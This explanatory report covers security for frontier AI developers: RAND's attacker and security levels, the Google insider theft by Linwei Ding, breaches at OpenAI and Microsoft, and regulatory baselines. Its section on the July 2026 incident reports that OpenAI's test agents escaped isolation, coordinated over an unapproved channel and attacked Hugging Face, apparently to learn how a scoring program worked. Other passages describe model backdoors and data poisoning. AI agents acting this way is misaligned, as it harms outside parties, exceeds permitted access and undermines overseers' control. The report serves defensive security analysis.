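# Security practices for frontier AI developers: data-centre protection, access control and threat-intelligence sharing

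## What is being protected, and from whom?

Frontier AI developers are companies that train AI models at or near the most capable level. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing power, named five leaders as of late 2025 in *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer*: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (also known as xAI). Securing such a company means stopping outsiders and disloyal staff from stealing, altering or disabling what it has built. Most of that work is also done at banks and software firms, such as managing passwords, updating software, locking doors and checking employees' backgrounds. Frontier AI developers are unusual because a few files hold a great deal of their value, and the people who want those files may work for a foreign intelligence service.

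### The assets and the harms

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who copies the files containing them can run the model. A developer also has algorithmic insights to protect. These are the know-how behind a model, and they exist in code, documents and people's heads. Other assets include the chips, the training runs in progress on them, and customer data, meaning what users type and how the model answers.

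Information security divides harms into losses of confidentiality (theft), integrity (tampering) and availability (interruption). *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) applies these categories to AI. Its example of theft is the copying of a model's weights. Its example of tampering is a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that an attacker trains into a model and can set off later, for instance with a trigger phrase. Its example of interruption is a denial-of-service attack, which overwhelms a data centre until it stops serving users. A training run is vulnerable to all three, since an intruder could copy the half-trained weights, poison the data or halt the machines. Attackers can also exploit hardware and firmware (the low-level software inside a device), a threat that the Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* lists alongside theft and sabotage.

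Banerjee and Aarne think market incentives already deal well with interruptions, because a company loses revenue and customers when its service goes down. This argument applies better to ordinary breakdowns than to a deliberate attack by a state, which could do damage well beyond one company's lost revenue.

### Why weights are an odd thing to guard

Model weights are expensive to produce. The US research organisation RAND (2024) cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra in *Securing AI Model Weights*, the study from which most of this field takes its vocabulary. Yet the weights take up only a few terabytes, which fit on a handful of ordinary disks. To use them, a thief also needs only the model's architecture, which the weights themselves may reveal, and computing power to run the model, which RAND put at less than half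 a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one).

A developer cannot revoke a stolen model the way a bank can cancel a stolen password. The copy works as well as the original, without the developer's monitoring or rules of use, and the thief can pass it on. RAND counted one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly.

The size of model weights helps defenders. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a think-tank report that draws on 21 experts, describes weights as "uniquely defensible" because nobody can memorise or recite terabytes, and smuggling them out over a network is hard to hide. Over a connection capped at one megabit per second, a two-terabyte file would take about six months to transfer. Few people need to read the whole file, because most uses can go through software that queries the model without revealing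 the weights. This is one reason RAND chose weights as the first thing to defend.

### Where the assets sit, and who guards them

Developers often own neither the chips their model weights run on nor the buildings that house those chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic do not own the vast majority of the computing power they use. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic mainly from Amazon and Google. The Atlantic Council's *Securing Cloud Infrastructure for AI* (2026) notes that developers enter such partnerships to be sure of getting capacity at all.

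OpenAI's computing capacity grew from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to an estimated 1.9 gigawatts two years later, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* converts OpenAI's disclosed figure into the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s, the Nvidia chip that analysts use as a standard unit. Google DeepMind and Meta's AI divisions presumably run mostly on their parent companies' machines, and xAI has its own Colossus data centres. The industry site Xpert.Digital reports that Anthropic also leases capacity at Colossus, which would mean it rents some of its capacity from a direct rival.

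A developer's insights are mostly in its office, on laptops and in chat threads. Its model weights may be in a cloud region, a group of data centres that a cloud company uses to serve many customers. They may instead be in a leased hall, which has only one customer but is staffed by another company's technicians. If the weights are on the developer's own campus, the developer is also the operator, the company that runs the data centre.

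The developer and the data-centre operator are each responsible for what they control. The developer decides which of its staff may access the weights, what software can read them and what may leave its network. The operator hires the guards, admits visitors and maintains the building. The entry for physical security in RAND's lowest benchmark consists of the words "data centers of cloud providers". A developer that rents machines relies on the operator's physical security, including its weaknesses. The SemiAnalysis article *Most Neoclouds Suck at Security* criticises security at neoclouds, the newer companies that rent out AI chips.

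The chip maker also has a share of the responsibility, because only the chip's design can keep data encrypted while the chip computes on them. The state has a share too, because it can vet people and watch foreign hackers in ways no company can. But American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) concludes that no US federal agency is responsible for analysing new risks to data centres, coordinating with industry and leading the response to an attack. A separate RAND report sketches four ways to split the work, ranging from government-enforced standards to self-regulation with shared intelligence.

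Security is weakest where the developer's responsibilities meet the data-centre operator's. A technician who works for the operator and has a key to the hall can reach the developer's machines, even though the developer doesn't know them. RAND's list of attack routes includes the "services and equipment the organization uses", which clearly covers a rented data centre.

### RAND's five attackers and five levels

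RAND sorted attackers by what they can put into a single operation and named the result operational capacity, or OC.

| Class | People | Budget | Time | What they start with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1, amateurs | One, with limited expertise | Up to $1,000 | Several days | Nothing |
| OC2, opportunistic professionals | One, broadly capable | Up to $10,000 | Several weeks | Personal hacking tools and servers |
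| OC3, crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider with far fewer resources | Up to $1 million | Several months | Major attack infrastructure, or the insider's own access |
| OC4, standard operations by leading cyber institutions | 100, from several professions | Up to $10 million | A year | Vast infrastructure, legal cover, interception of communications |
| OC5, top-priority operations by the strongest states | 1,000, with skills years ahead of public knowledge | Up to $1 billion | Years | State infrastructure and access from decades of work |

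RAND estimates that the top cyber powers can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, while OC5 covers only the few operations they prioritise most. RAND grouped criminal gangs and disgruntled employees together in OC3 because defending against either costs about the same, though the measures overlap only in part.

Each security level, SL1 to SL5, is the protection a system needs to stop the attacker class with the same number. The assurance is weaker at the higher levels, going from a system that "can likely thwart" its attackers at SL3 to one that "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most" of them at SL5.

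To work out what each level must contain, RAND listed 38 attack vectors, or routes to the weights, in nine groups. Fifteen are conventional hacking: running unauthorised code (four), stealing or abusing credentials (four), breaking the access-control system (four) and bypassing it (three). Seven involve physical access, from a planted USB device to a military takeover. Five rely on people, for example through bribery, extortion or a spy who applies for a job. Another five are specific to AI, including distillation, which means training a new model on the original's answers. Three go through suppliers. The last three obtain data by wiretapping, by picking up signals that equipment leaks, or by crossing an air gap (the lack of any connection between a network and the outside world).

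Experts then rated each route for each attacker class from 1 (up to a 20 percent chance of success) to 5 (more than 80 percent). The ratings are for attacks on an average technology company with SL1 defences, and an attack counts as a success if it brings the attacker one useful step closer to the weights, even if the weights aren't stolen. Social engineering, which means tricking staff into giving something away, scored 3 even for amateurs and 5 from OC3 upwards. Planting a job candidate scored 1 for everyone up to OC3, 3 for OC4 and 5 for OC5.

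The ratings identify a set of attacks that only states can realistically carry out, but RAND is inconsistent about how many there are. The count is eight in the main text, "about a dozen" in the overview and nine in the table of ratings. The discrepancy matters little in practice, but it suggests that the ratings are not very precise.

### What each level adds

At SL2, a company applies ordinary good security practice everywhere. It keeps weights on servers and never on laptops, holds the encryption keys in a dedicated system, logs every sensitive interaction and brings in outsiders to test its defences. Guards let only authorised people into the data centre. RAND excluded insiders from the threat model for SL2, although it called them one of the biggest risks to a company at this level.

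SL3 adds protection against insiders. Fewer people may access the weights, and only through an interface that makes copying hard. Sensitive actions need approval from more than one person. The company runs an insider-threat programme, sweeps the premises for planted devices and hires an elite outside team to attack it. It also has two independent layers of security, so that one failure does not expose the weights.

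From SL4 on, the company no longer relies on software alone at the critical points. Hardware limits how fast data can leave, and confidential computing, a feature of some chips, keeps the weights encrypted except inside a protected part of the processor. Staff may not bring devices near the machines, and the company vets its investors. Security now has four independent layers, and RAND expected companies to sacrifice significantly more productivity and convenience than at lower levels.

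An SL5 company keeps its weights, except those in production use, on a network with no outside connection. Nobody enters unsupervised. Critical hardware and software come from in-house teams or extremely reliable suppliers. Protection has eight layers and matches what the US government requires for its most sensitive intelligence. RAND wrote in 2024 that reaching SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from the national security community. A separate project, the SL5 Standard, has since tried to spell out the requirements. A speaker in *Security: Datacenter & Model Weight*, an undated talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, guessed that most companies were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3.

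### Limits of the scale

The levels rest on expert judgement. RAND interviewed 32 people, 14 of them staff at frontier AI companies, and described its ratings as a rough "center of mass" of their opinions. It called the benchmarks preliminary and said that nobody should use the levels as a standard. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would hold off any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. They also disagreed about whether a company must limit access to the weights to the low tens of people. A claim to have reached SL4 is therefore less definite than a claim to have reached SL2, because it depends a good deal on whose list of measures the company used.

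Some of the ratings are probably out of date, too. In 2024 RAND's experts gave a lone professional a 20 to 40 percent chance of finding and exploiting a zero-day, a flaw still unknown to the software's maker. SemiAnalysis reports that Anthropic's Project Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak are now finding new vulnerabilities. If attackers get similar help, that estimate is too low. RAND's scale also measures attackers in people, money and months, and it has no class for misaligned AI agents, which Banerjee and Aarne count among the possible culprits.

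The larger gap is that RAND studied the theft, copying and mimicry of weights but deliberately left out the poisoning of training data, because it is seldom part of a theft. Banerjee and Aarne found no equivalent framework for tampering. They cite work by Anthropic researchers in which 250 malicious documents were enough to put a backdoor into models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. An attacker can plant such documents on the public internet without entering the developer's network, so a company could meet every SL4 measure for guarding its weights and still train on poisoned documents.

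### From weights to know-how

Stolen weights give an attacker one working model, while stolen know-how can improve every model the attacker trains afterwards, provided it has the chips, data and engineers to use it. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, published in July 2026 by a second RAND team (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), extended the scale to cover know-how. Its example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a way of training models on people's judgements of their answers. Someone who had obtained the method before its publication would have had no model to run, but could have used it to make their own later models far more useful.

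Know-how is much harder to isolate than weights. A developer can confine weights to a few servers, but researchers need constant access to their methods, and the same training recipe may exist in code, in a document and in several people's memories. Some of the most valuable ideas also take very few words to convey. Workshop participants said that the attention mechanism, the core of the transformer design behind today's language models, could have leaked through an overheard phone call. A data cap that would delay the transfer of a weights file by months would not stop that kind of leak.

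The team counted 44 attack vectors, most of them carried over from the earlier list. The six new ones include former employees, reading over someone's shoulder, and elicitation (drawing information out of people in conversation). Experts judged that even amateurs could use several of the vectors, including exposed credentials and misconfigured systems, because these rely on the defender's mistakes and take little skill.

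The five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, supplement the levels for weights, and a company may aim for different levels in each, such as level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its insights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consider the main defence to be compartmentalisation, dividing knowledge so that few people hold all of it. At ISL2, staff informally limit sensitive work to those who need it. ISL3 adds formal compartments with code words and their own non-disclosure agreements, and ISL4 separates the compartments cryptographically. At ISL5, nobody may work in two of the top compartments or work remotely on the protected insights, and some staff might live on site. The team acknowledges that compartmentalisation particularly hampers AI research, where people often need to combine ideas from several areas.

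The evidence on protecting insights is thinner than the evidence on protecting weights. Twenty experts gave a yes-or-no judgement on each route, and the team converted their answers into a five-point scale. The experts agreed on the basics and on the danger from insiders. They disagreed about shielded rooms and soundproofing, largely according to their careers. Most of those from intelligence considered these measures essential against states, while some from conventional cybersecurity doubted that they were worth the money. The team left it to the companies to decide which insights, if any, deserve such protection.

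## What thefts, intrusions and attacks are on record?

In the most fully documented theft from a frontier AI developer, an employee stole know-how. Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, spent about a year copying confidential files about the company's AI supercomputers before anyone there noticed.

### The Ding case

Google hired Ding in 2019 to write software that helps graphics processing units (GPUs), a type of chip widely used for AI, run efficiently. The job gave him legitimate access to confidential material about the data centres. According to the US Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2024), he uploaded that material to a personal cloud account from 21 May 2022 until 2 May 2023. He evaded Google's automatic monitoring of data transfers by first moving the contents into a different type of file.

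According to the dates in the US Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft*, Ding received a job offer from Rongshu, a Chinese start-up, about three weeks after the first upload. The offer was for the post of chief technology officer, at roughly $14,800 a month plus a bonus and stock. Ding spent five months in China that winter and met investors on Rongshu's behalf. By the end of May 2023 he had founded his own company there, Zhisuan, which planned to build software for managing AI work across large numbers of chips. He did not tell Google about either company.

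In November 2023, while still employed by Google, Ding pitched Zhisuan to investors in Beijing. The Wire China describes a slide on which he claimed to be one of fewer than ten people in the world able to build computing platforms from tens of thousands of chips. He was a mid-level engineer at Google. A Zhisuan document from the same month referred to Google's platform and contained the line "we just need to replicate and upgrade it".

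Google had a chance to catch Ding in early December 2023, when it detected a new batch of uploads to a second personal account. Ding told an investigator that he wanted a record of his own work and had no plans to leave. He then signed a statement that he had deleted everything, but didn't mention the more than 500 files he had uploaded earlier, and Google apparently didn't look for them. According to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, he downloaded the stolen files to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned on 26 December, so the download came after he signed the statement.

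Google learned of the Beijing presentation on 29 December. It locked Ding's laptop remotely, searched his network history and found the uploads, which had begun about nineteen months earlier and continued for a year. Ding had a one-way ticket to Beijing for 7 January. The FBI searched for evidence on 6 January, and agents arrested him in March 2024.

Google's security measures, according to prosecutors, included guards, cameras, badge readers, two-factor logins, file-transfer logs, and a database of badge and network records that software and analysts both checked for suspicious patterns. Prosecutors had good reason to make the list long, because US law protects a trade secret only if its owner took reasonable steps to keep it secret. One check compared where an employee's badge was with where the employee logged in. But while Ding was in China, a colleague scanned Ding's badge at the entrance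 to his Google building. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, relaying the San Francisco broadcaster KQED, identifies the colleague as an intern. Investigators discovered the scan only when they watched the entrance footage at the end of December.

### What Ding took, and what the court made of it

The original charges covered designs for two generations of Google's own AI chip, the Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), specifications for its GPU systems, and the software that assigns work to thousands of chips at once. Later charges added a custom network card. Some of the chip designs were meant to give Google an edge over Amazon and Microsoft and make it less dependent on Nvidia, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). None of the charges concerned model weights, so a rival with these files would still have had to make or buy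 chips and then train a model.

Accounts of how much he took vary. The 2024 indictment put the number at more than 500 files. In February 2025 the US Department of Justice brought a wider indictment, which raised the count to more than 1,000, according to NDTV Profit. At trial, prosecutors presented evidence on more than 2,000 pages of confidential information. Infobae's *Condenan a un exingeniero de Google por robar secretos comerciales* (2026), citing earlier Reuters coverage, gives about 14,000 pages, of which 105 contained trade secrets. Some of these figures count files and others count pages, and confidential information includes more than trade secrets, but the page counts are still hard to reconcile.

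Ding's lawyers argued that many Google employees and contractors could open much of the material, and that nobody had shown he made commercial use of it. Prosecutors had said that Google limited the trade secrets to staff whose duties required them. Both descriptions of access could be true, since a restricted group at a company of Google's size may still include many people. In January 2026, after an eleven-day trial, the jury convicted Ding on seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage.

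In August 2026 the trial judge, Vince Chhabria, overturned what the Justice Department had called the first conviction on AI-related economic espionage charges. He acquitted Ding on all seven espionage counts because the evidence could not show that Ding knew or intended his conduct would benefit the Chinese government. In a passage of the ruling quoted in Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*, the judge limited the question to the period from May 2022 to April 2023, when Ding was taking the files. Prosecutors had argued that Ding meant to help two entities under Chinese government control. They had also pointed to his application to a state-sponsored talent programme in Shanghai, in which he promised to help China build computing infrastructure of international standard. That part of their case was weakened because he applied in late 2023, after the period the judge considered.

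In his August ruling, the judge found the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. At sentencing on 1 September, he called it a "systematic, brazen effort to steal Google's property". The two descriptions don't strictly contradict each other, because the first bears on whether Ding was working for a state and the second on how much punishment he deserved. The first is more worrying for a company's security team, because this disorganised thief went undetected for nineteen months.

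Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison. Each trade-secret count carried a maximum of ten years, but the sentencing guidelines recommended zero to six months, which the judge considered too lenient. He also ordered two years of supervised release and about $189,000 in restitution. The size of the fine is unclear because NDTV Profit reports $25,000, while *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) reports $2,500.

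Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. In October 2026 the State Department sanctioned his business network, which consists of five Chinese entities according to Hess (2026), *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*. Sanctions require less proof than a criminal conviction, so they don't settle whether Ding was helping the Chinese state.

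### When staff move to a rival

Engineers often change employers, and a developer can find it hard to prove that one who left for a competitor took its secrets. Elon Musk's xAI sued OpenAI in September 2025, alleging that former employees had taken confidential information, including source code for its Grok chatbot, when they left for OpenAI. It also accused OpenAI of poaching them and encouraging them to steal.

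Judge Rita Lin dismissed xAI's trade secrets suit against OpenAI in February 2026 but allowed xAI to try again. She wrote that the complaint "does not point to any misconduct by OpenAI" and instead pointed to eight employees who had left xAI for OpenAI at around the same time, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026). xAI accused two of them of stealing source code while they were talking to an OpenAI recruiter. Engadget's *xAI's trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI has been dismissed* reports that xAI did not claim the recruiter had told them to do so.

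The amended complaint relied heavily on one engineer, Xuechen Li, who had given a presentation while OpenAI was recruiting him. On 15 June Lin dismissed that version too, this time without leave to amend. Reuters' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI* reports that she did so because xAI had shown neither that OpenAI induced Li to take secrets nor that he disclosed any in the presentation. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026), she held that asking a new hire to talk about past work does not amount to encouraging theft.

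These rulings concern OpenAI's liability and don't establish whether any of the former employees took code. xAI has separately sued a former engineer who intended to join OpenAI. The rulings suggest that a developer cannot count on the courts to recover know-how that has gone to a competitor. An interviewer can learn a lot by asking a candidate about previous projects, and the previous employer has little to sue over without evidence of a request for secrets or of a particular secret that changed hands. Copying files, by contrast, leaves logs, as Google found when it eventually checked.

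### Intrusions by outsiders

In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and took details about the design of its technology from a forum where employees discussed their work. Metz (2024) reported in the New York Times article *A Hacker Stole OpenAI Secrets* that the hacker did not reach the systems where the company builds and keeps its models. OpenAI's executives told staff in April 2023 and also told the board. They did not tell the public, because the hacker had taken no customer or partner data, or the FBI, because they believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government. The public learned of the breach from Metz's article more than a year later.

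Outsiders do not know how much the hacker learned. The hacker evidently did not reach the weights but did gain access to researchers' conversations, which may contain the kind of short, valuable idea that RAND's second team worried about. Staff disagreed about what the breach meant. After it, Leopold Aschenbrenner, then a manager at OpenAI, wrote to the board that the company was not doing enough to stop the Chinese government and other adversaries from stealing its secrets. OpenAI later dismissed him. He linked the dismissal to his security warnings, but OpenAI denied the link and disputed his description of its defences.

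State hackers have broken into Microsoft, one of the companies whose data centres OpenAI rents. In May and June 2023, hackers linked to China read the email of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary. They had obtained a Microsoft signing key, which let them forge proof of identity for other people's accounts. The US State Department noticed the intrusion in its own logs and alerted Microsoft. The US Cyber Safety Review Board (2024), a government panel that investigated major incidents, concluded in *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* that Microsoft could have prevented the intrusion. At the time of the review, Microsoft still didn't know how or when the hackers had obtained the key.

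Months later a group that Microsoft calls Midnight Blizzard, and attributes to the Russian state, got into the company's own email. It entered in late November 2023 through an old test account with a weak login and read messages of senior executives and of security and legal staff. Microsoft detected the group on 12 January 2024. A week later, in *Microsoft Actions Following Attack by Nation State Actor Midnight Blizzard* (2024), it wrote that it had no evidence that the group had accessed source code or AI systems. In March it reported that the hackers had since used information from the stolen emails to get into some of its source code repositories.

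Neither Microsoft case involved any known loss of model weights, so they are only indirect evidence about AI developers' security. But they show that two states broke into a very large cloud company with far more security staff than a young AI developer is likely to have. Microsoft also changed its position on source code, which is a reason to treat any company's first account of a breach as provisional.

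### An attack from inside the test environment

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents (models that carry out multi-step tasks with software tools) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking abilities in an environment that it had meant to keep isolated. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI worked out on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

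In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, counted about 1,200 agents that had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through a channel OpenAI had not approved. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought the agents' main aim was to find out how the test's scoring program worked, rather than to steal the answers. This interpretation of the agents' recorded reasoning and behaviour is less certain than the fact that they got out.

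Isolation failed both between agents and between the test and the internet. Most of the measures in RAND's levels are meant to keep attackers out and prevent the theft of weights. The Hugging Face attack required neither stolen weights nor a disloyal employee, and the first victim was another company. A developer that runs such tests therefore also needs its network boundary to protect outsiders from its own systems.

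### Thefts that nobody reports

None of these cases involves a state stealing the weights of a leading closed model (one whose developer does not publish the weights), and no such theft appears to be publicly known. This is reassuring only to the extent that the public would be likely to hear of such a theft.

An intelligence service that had copied a model would want to keep the theft secret, because publicity would prompt the developer to find and close the route. It could run the copy on its own machines for years, and the developer might never notice. Google took nineteen months to discover a thief whom a judge called feeble, and did so after learning about a conference talk. A developer that did notice a theft might not disclose it. Listed companies in the US must tell investors about a cyber incident that they consider material, but private companies have no such duty, and OpenAI kept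 the forum breach from the public for more than a year.

A lack of public reports can be weak evidence that no state has stolen a leading model's weights. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an analyst initially puts the chance of such a theft at 30 percent, and thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the public would have heard about it by now. Hearing nothing should lower the analyst's estimate only to about 26 percent. If the chance of the public hearing were 80 percent, the estimate should fall to about 8 percent. The disagreement is therefore mostly about detection and disclosure, and the published cases give little reason to think that either is reliable. The lack of reports is not evidence that a theft has happened, so the initial 30 percent must be based on something else, such as judgements of what states can do and how well developers are defended.

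The public record is also a poor guide to which threats are most common. Insiders such as Ding probably feature prominently because employers can identify them and prosecutors can arrest them, which is seldom possible with hackers working for foreign governments. Developers can also lose a model's value when no files are stolen, because distillation lets a rival copy much of what the model does without access to its weights.

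## Which security baselines exist, and which are binding?

Most security baselines (stated minimum sets of protective measures) for frontier AI developers are voluntary. The main legal duty to protect a model comes from Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act, which since August 2025 has required an "adequate level" of cybersecurity for the most capable models and the physical infrastructure they run on. A California law in force since January 2026 and a New York law that takes effect a year later mainly require developers to publish security plans that they write themselves.

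The industry's own baseline is *Foundational Security Practices*, from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading developers. The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) is meant for AI systems in general. In the US, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is adapting its catalogue of security measures to AI, and its *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* (2025) records the project's progress. The EU also has a voluntary code, which the European Commission (2025) published to show developers how to meet Article 55.

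| Baseline | Issuer and date | Buildings | Access | Staff | Information sharing | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foundational Security Practices | Frontier Model Forum, July 2024 | Mentioned, but no measures listed | Detailed | Monitoring and training | Nothing | Voluntary |
| Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI | UK government, January 2025 | Nothing specific | General controls | Training | Disclosure of vulnerabilities | Voluntary |
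| Control overlays | NIST, begun 2025 | Not yet written | Not yet written | Not yet written | Not yet written | Optional |
| AI Act, Article 55 | EU, enforceable since August 2026 | "Physical infrastructure", in general terms | General terms | Nothing specific | Serious incidents, to the EU's AI Office | Binding |
| Code of Practice, security chapter | European Commission, July 2025 | Restricted entry and inspections | Detailed | Background checks, training, integrity tests | Reports to the AI Office | Voluntary way of showing compliance with Article 55 |
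| SB 53 | California, in force January 2026 | Left to the developer | Developer publishes how it secures weights | Left to the developer | Serious incidents, to the state | Binding duty to publish a plan and follow it |
| RAISE Act | New York, in force January 2027 | Left to the developer | Developer publishes its plan | Left to the developer | Serious incidents, to the state | Binding, similar to SB 53 |

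### The voluntary baselines

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024, two months before the security guidance came out, according to the dates in the Forum's *Publications*.

The Forum's guidance mostly applies established cybersecurity practice to AI. It recommends giving people and programs only the access they need, and checking identities and devices even inside the company's own network. Critical operations should require two or more administrators to act together, a form of two-person authorisation that RAND's scale introduces at SL3. The guidance also recommends encrypting weights in storage and in transit, monitoring staff accounts for unusual activity and staging mock attacks.

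The Frontier Model Forum calls physical security foundational, but its list of recommendations includes no physical measures and does not mention background checks. The list also doesn't specify which attackers a company should be able to stop, so a developer could follow all of it without knowing whether its defences would stop a criminal gang or only an amateur. The Forum drew the list from what its members had published and from talks with their security staff, so it is better evidence of what these companies could agree on than of how much security they need. The Forum still cautioned that the recommendations "may not apply to all firms in all situations".

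The Forum described this guidance as the start of a series. Its later papers include one on incident reporting from May 2026 and one on security practices for AI agents from 3 June 2026, about five weeks before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. None of the titles it has published since refers to data centres or protecting weights.

In April 2024 the US National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), together with the FBI and agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, published *Deploying AI Systems Securely*, a guidance document with no legal force. It recommends keeping weights in a separate, tightly restricted part of the network. The agencies wrote it for organisations that run AI systems built by somebody else, so it suits a bank or a ministry that hosts a model better than it suits the company that trained it.

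NIST's project may be more important, because its catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53, already applies to US federal agencies and shapes the rules for cloud companies that serve them. NIST plans five overlays for AI, each a selection of controls from that catalogue adapted to a particular use. Four are for organisations that use AI assistants, predictive models, single agents or groups of agents, and the fifth is for developers.

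Progress has been slow. NIST published a concept paper in August 2025 and aimed to release a first public draft early in the 2026 fiscal year, which began that October. In January 2026 it released an annotated outline for discussion at a workshop (NIST, 2026). The outline covers predictive AI (systems that classify or forecast), so it contains little about securing a frontier developer. For the developers' overlay, NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* (2025) proposed linking the catalogue to existing guidance on secure software and misuse, but described the resources for this as "pending".

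On 20 October 2026 the project page still listed only the concept paper and the outline. NIST renamed the project in that day's update because an executive order of 29 September had told federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence". Even finished overlays would be optional, since NIST says organisations may use as many or as few of the suggestions as they like.

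The UK's approach is to turn a national code for AI security into an international standard. The government argued that AI needs its own code because it has weaknesses that ordinary software lacks, such as data poisoning and indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads. The European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) has since issued a standard based on the code. The standard is not a law, but customers can write it into contracts and regulators can refer to it. It sets minimum requirements for many kinds of AI systems, and these are unlikely to be enough for a company whose model weights a foreign intelligence service wants.

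### What the EU asks for

Article 55 of the EU AI Act covers general-purpose AI models "with systemic risk", meaning models capable enough to cause harm across the EU market. The Act presumes that a model qualifies if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Companies that put such models on the market must assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure. The Act does not specify what level of protection is adequate.

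The security chapter of the Code of Practice is meant to fill that gap. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, considers it the clearest statement so far of how the EU expects frontier developers to test and secure their models. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, describes the chapter's contents as "mandates", which overstates their legal force. *Overview of the Code of Practice* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025) explains that a provider may ignore the Code and demonstrate compliance with the Act in some other way. If a provider does sign, adherence to the Code is not conclusive evidence that it has obeyed the Act.

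OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon have signed the whole Code. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta declined to sign. Meta is still subject to Article 55 and has to make its own case that its protection is adequate.

The *Code of Practice*, whose full text Zacherl (2025) has put on an unofficial website, requires each signatory to define a "Security Goal" that names the attackers its defences are meant to stop. These must include insiders and "non-state external threats". The Code defines non-state external threats almost exactly as RAND defines the crime syndicates in OC3, but with a budget of up to €1 million instead of $1 million, so the Code's minimum goal corresponds to SL3.

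Foreign intelligence services do not appear by name, but the goal must also cover "other expected threat actors", and the developer must take into account its models' current and expected capabilities. A developer would struggle to argue that it expects no state attacks, since Chinese and Russian hackers have both broken into Microsoft. But the Code lets the developer judge this first, and a goal that includes states in principle could still assume fairly weak state attackers.

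An appendix lists measures for reaching the goal. The developer keeps a register of every device and location that stores model parameters (weights), and receives an alert when someone copies them to a device it does not manage. It encrypts the parameters in storage and in transit, and decrypts them only into memory that loses its contents when the power goes off. Only necessary staff may enter the data centre, and the developer regularly inspects the site for unauthorised people and devices. The appendix also lists confidential computing, but only "as appropriate".

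The European Commission lists explicit authorisation for access by software and staff, which the developer reviews at least every six months, and limits on how much data an interface can release. It also lists background checks for employees and contractors who have, or might reasonably obtain, access to unreleased weights, as well as training staff to recognise insider threats and periodically testing their integrity. The insider measures also cover the models themselves, which the developer runs in isolated environments so that they can't copy their own weights out.

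The Code's appendix is stricter than RAND's SL3 in some places and looser in others. It includes confidential computing, which RAND introduced only at SL4. Under the Code, developers should also look for poisoned training data, which RAND's study left out. But the appendix does not include two-person authorisation, which the companies' own association recommends. Nearly all its specific measures concern weights. The general rules on passwords, networks and software updates offer some protection against a hacker reading researchers' discussions, as happened at OpenAI in 2023, but the appendix contains nothing like the compartments that RAND's second team proposed for know-how.

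Developers may replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective, and they may phase measures in as a model becomes more capable. A model is exempt from the Code's security commitment if it is less capable than some model whose weights anyone can download. This makes sense for theft, since a thief would gain little by stealing a model worse than a free one. But as open models improve, more of a company's older models will become exempt. For models that are not exempt, the commitment lasts until the developer publishes or securely deletes the weights, including while customers use the model through the developer's own service.

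In return for this flexibility, the developer must, before putting a model on the market, send a report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The report describes the Security Goal, every security measure and any departure from the list. It also explains how far the measures match outside guidance, such as RAND's study of model weights, which the Code gives as an example. The AI Office receives the report without redactions, except where national security law requires them, and the public sees at most a summary. For its most capable models, the developer must normally update the report at least every six months.

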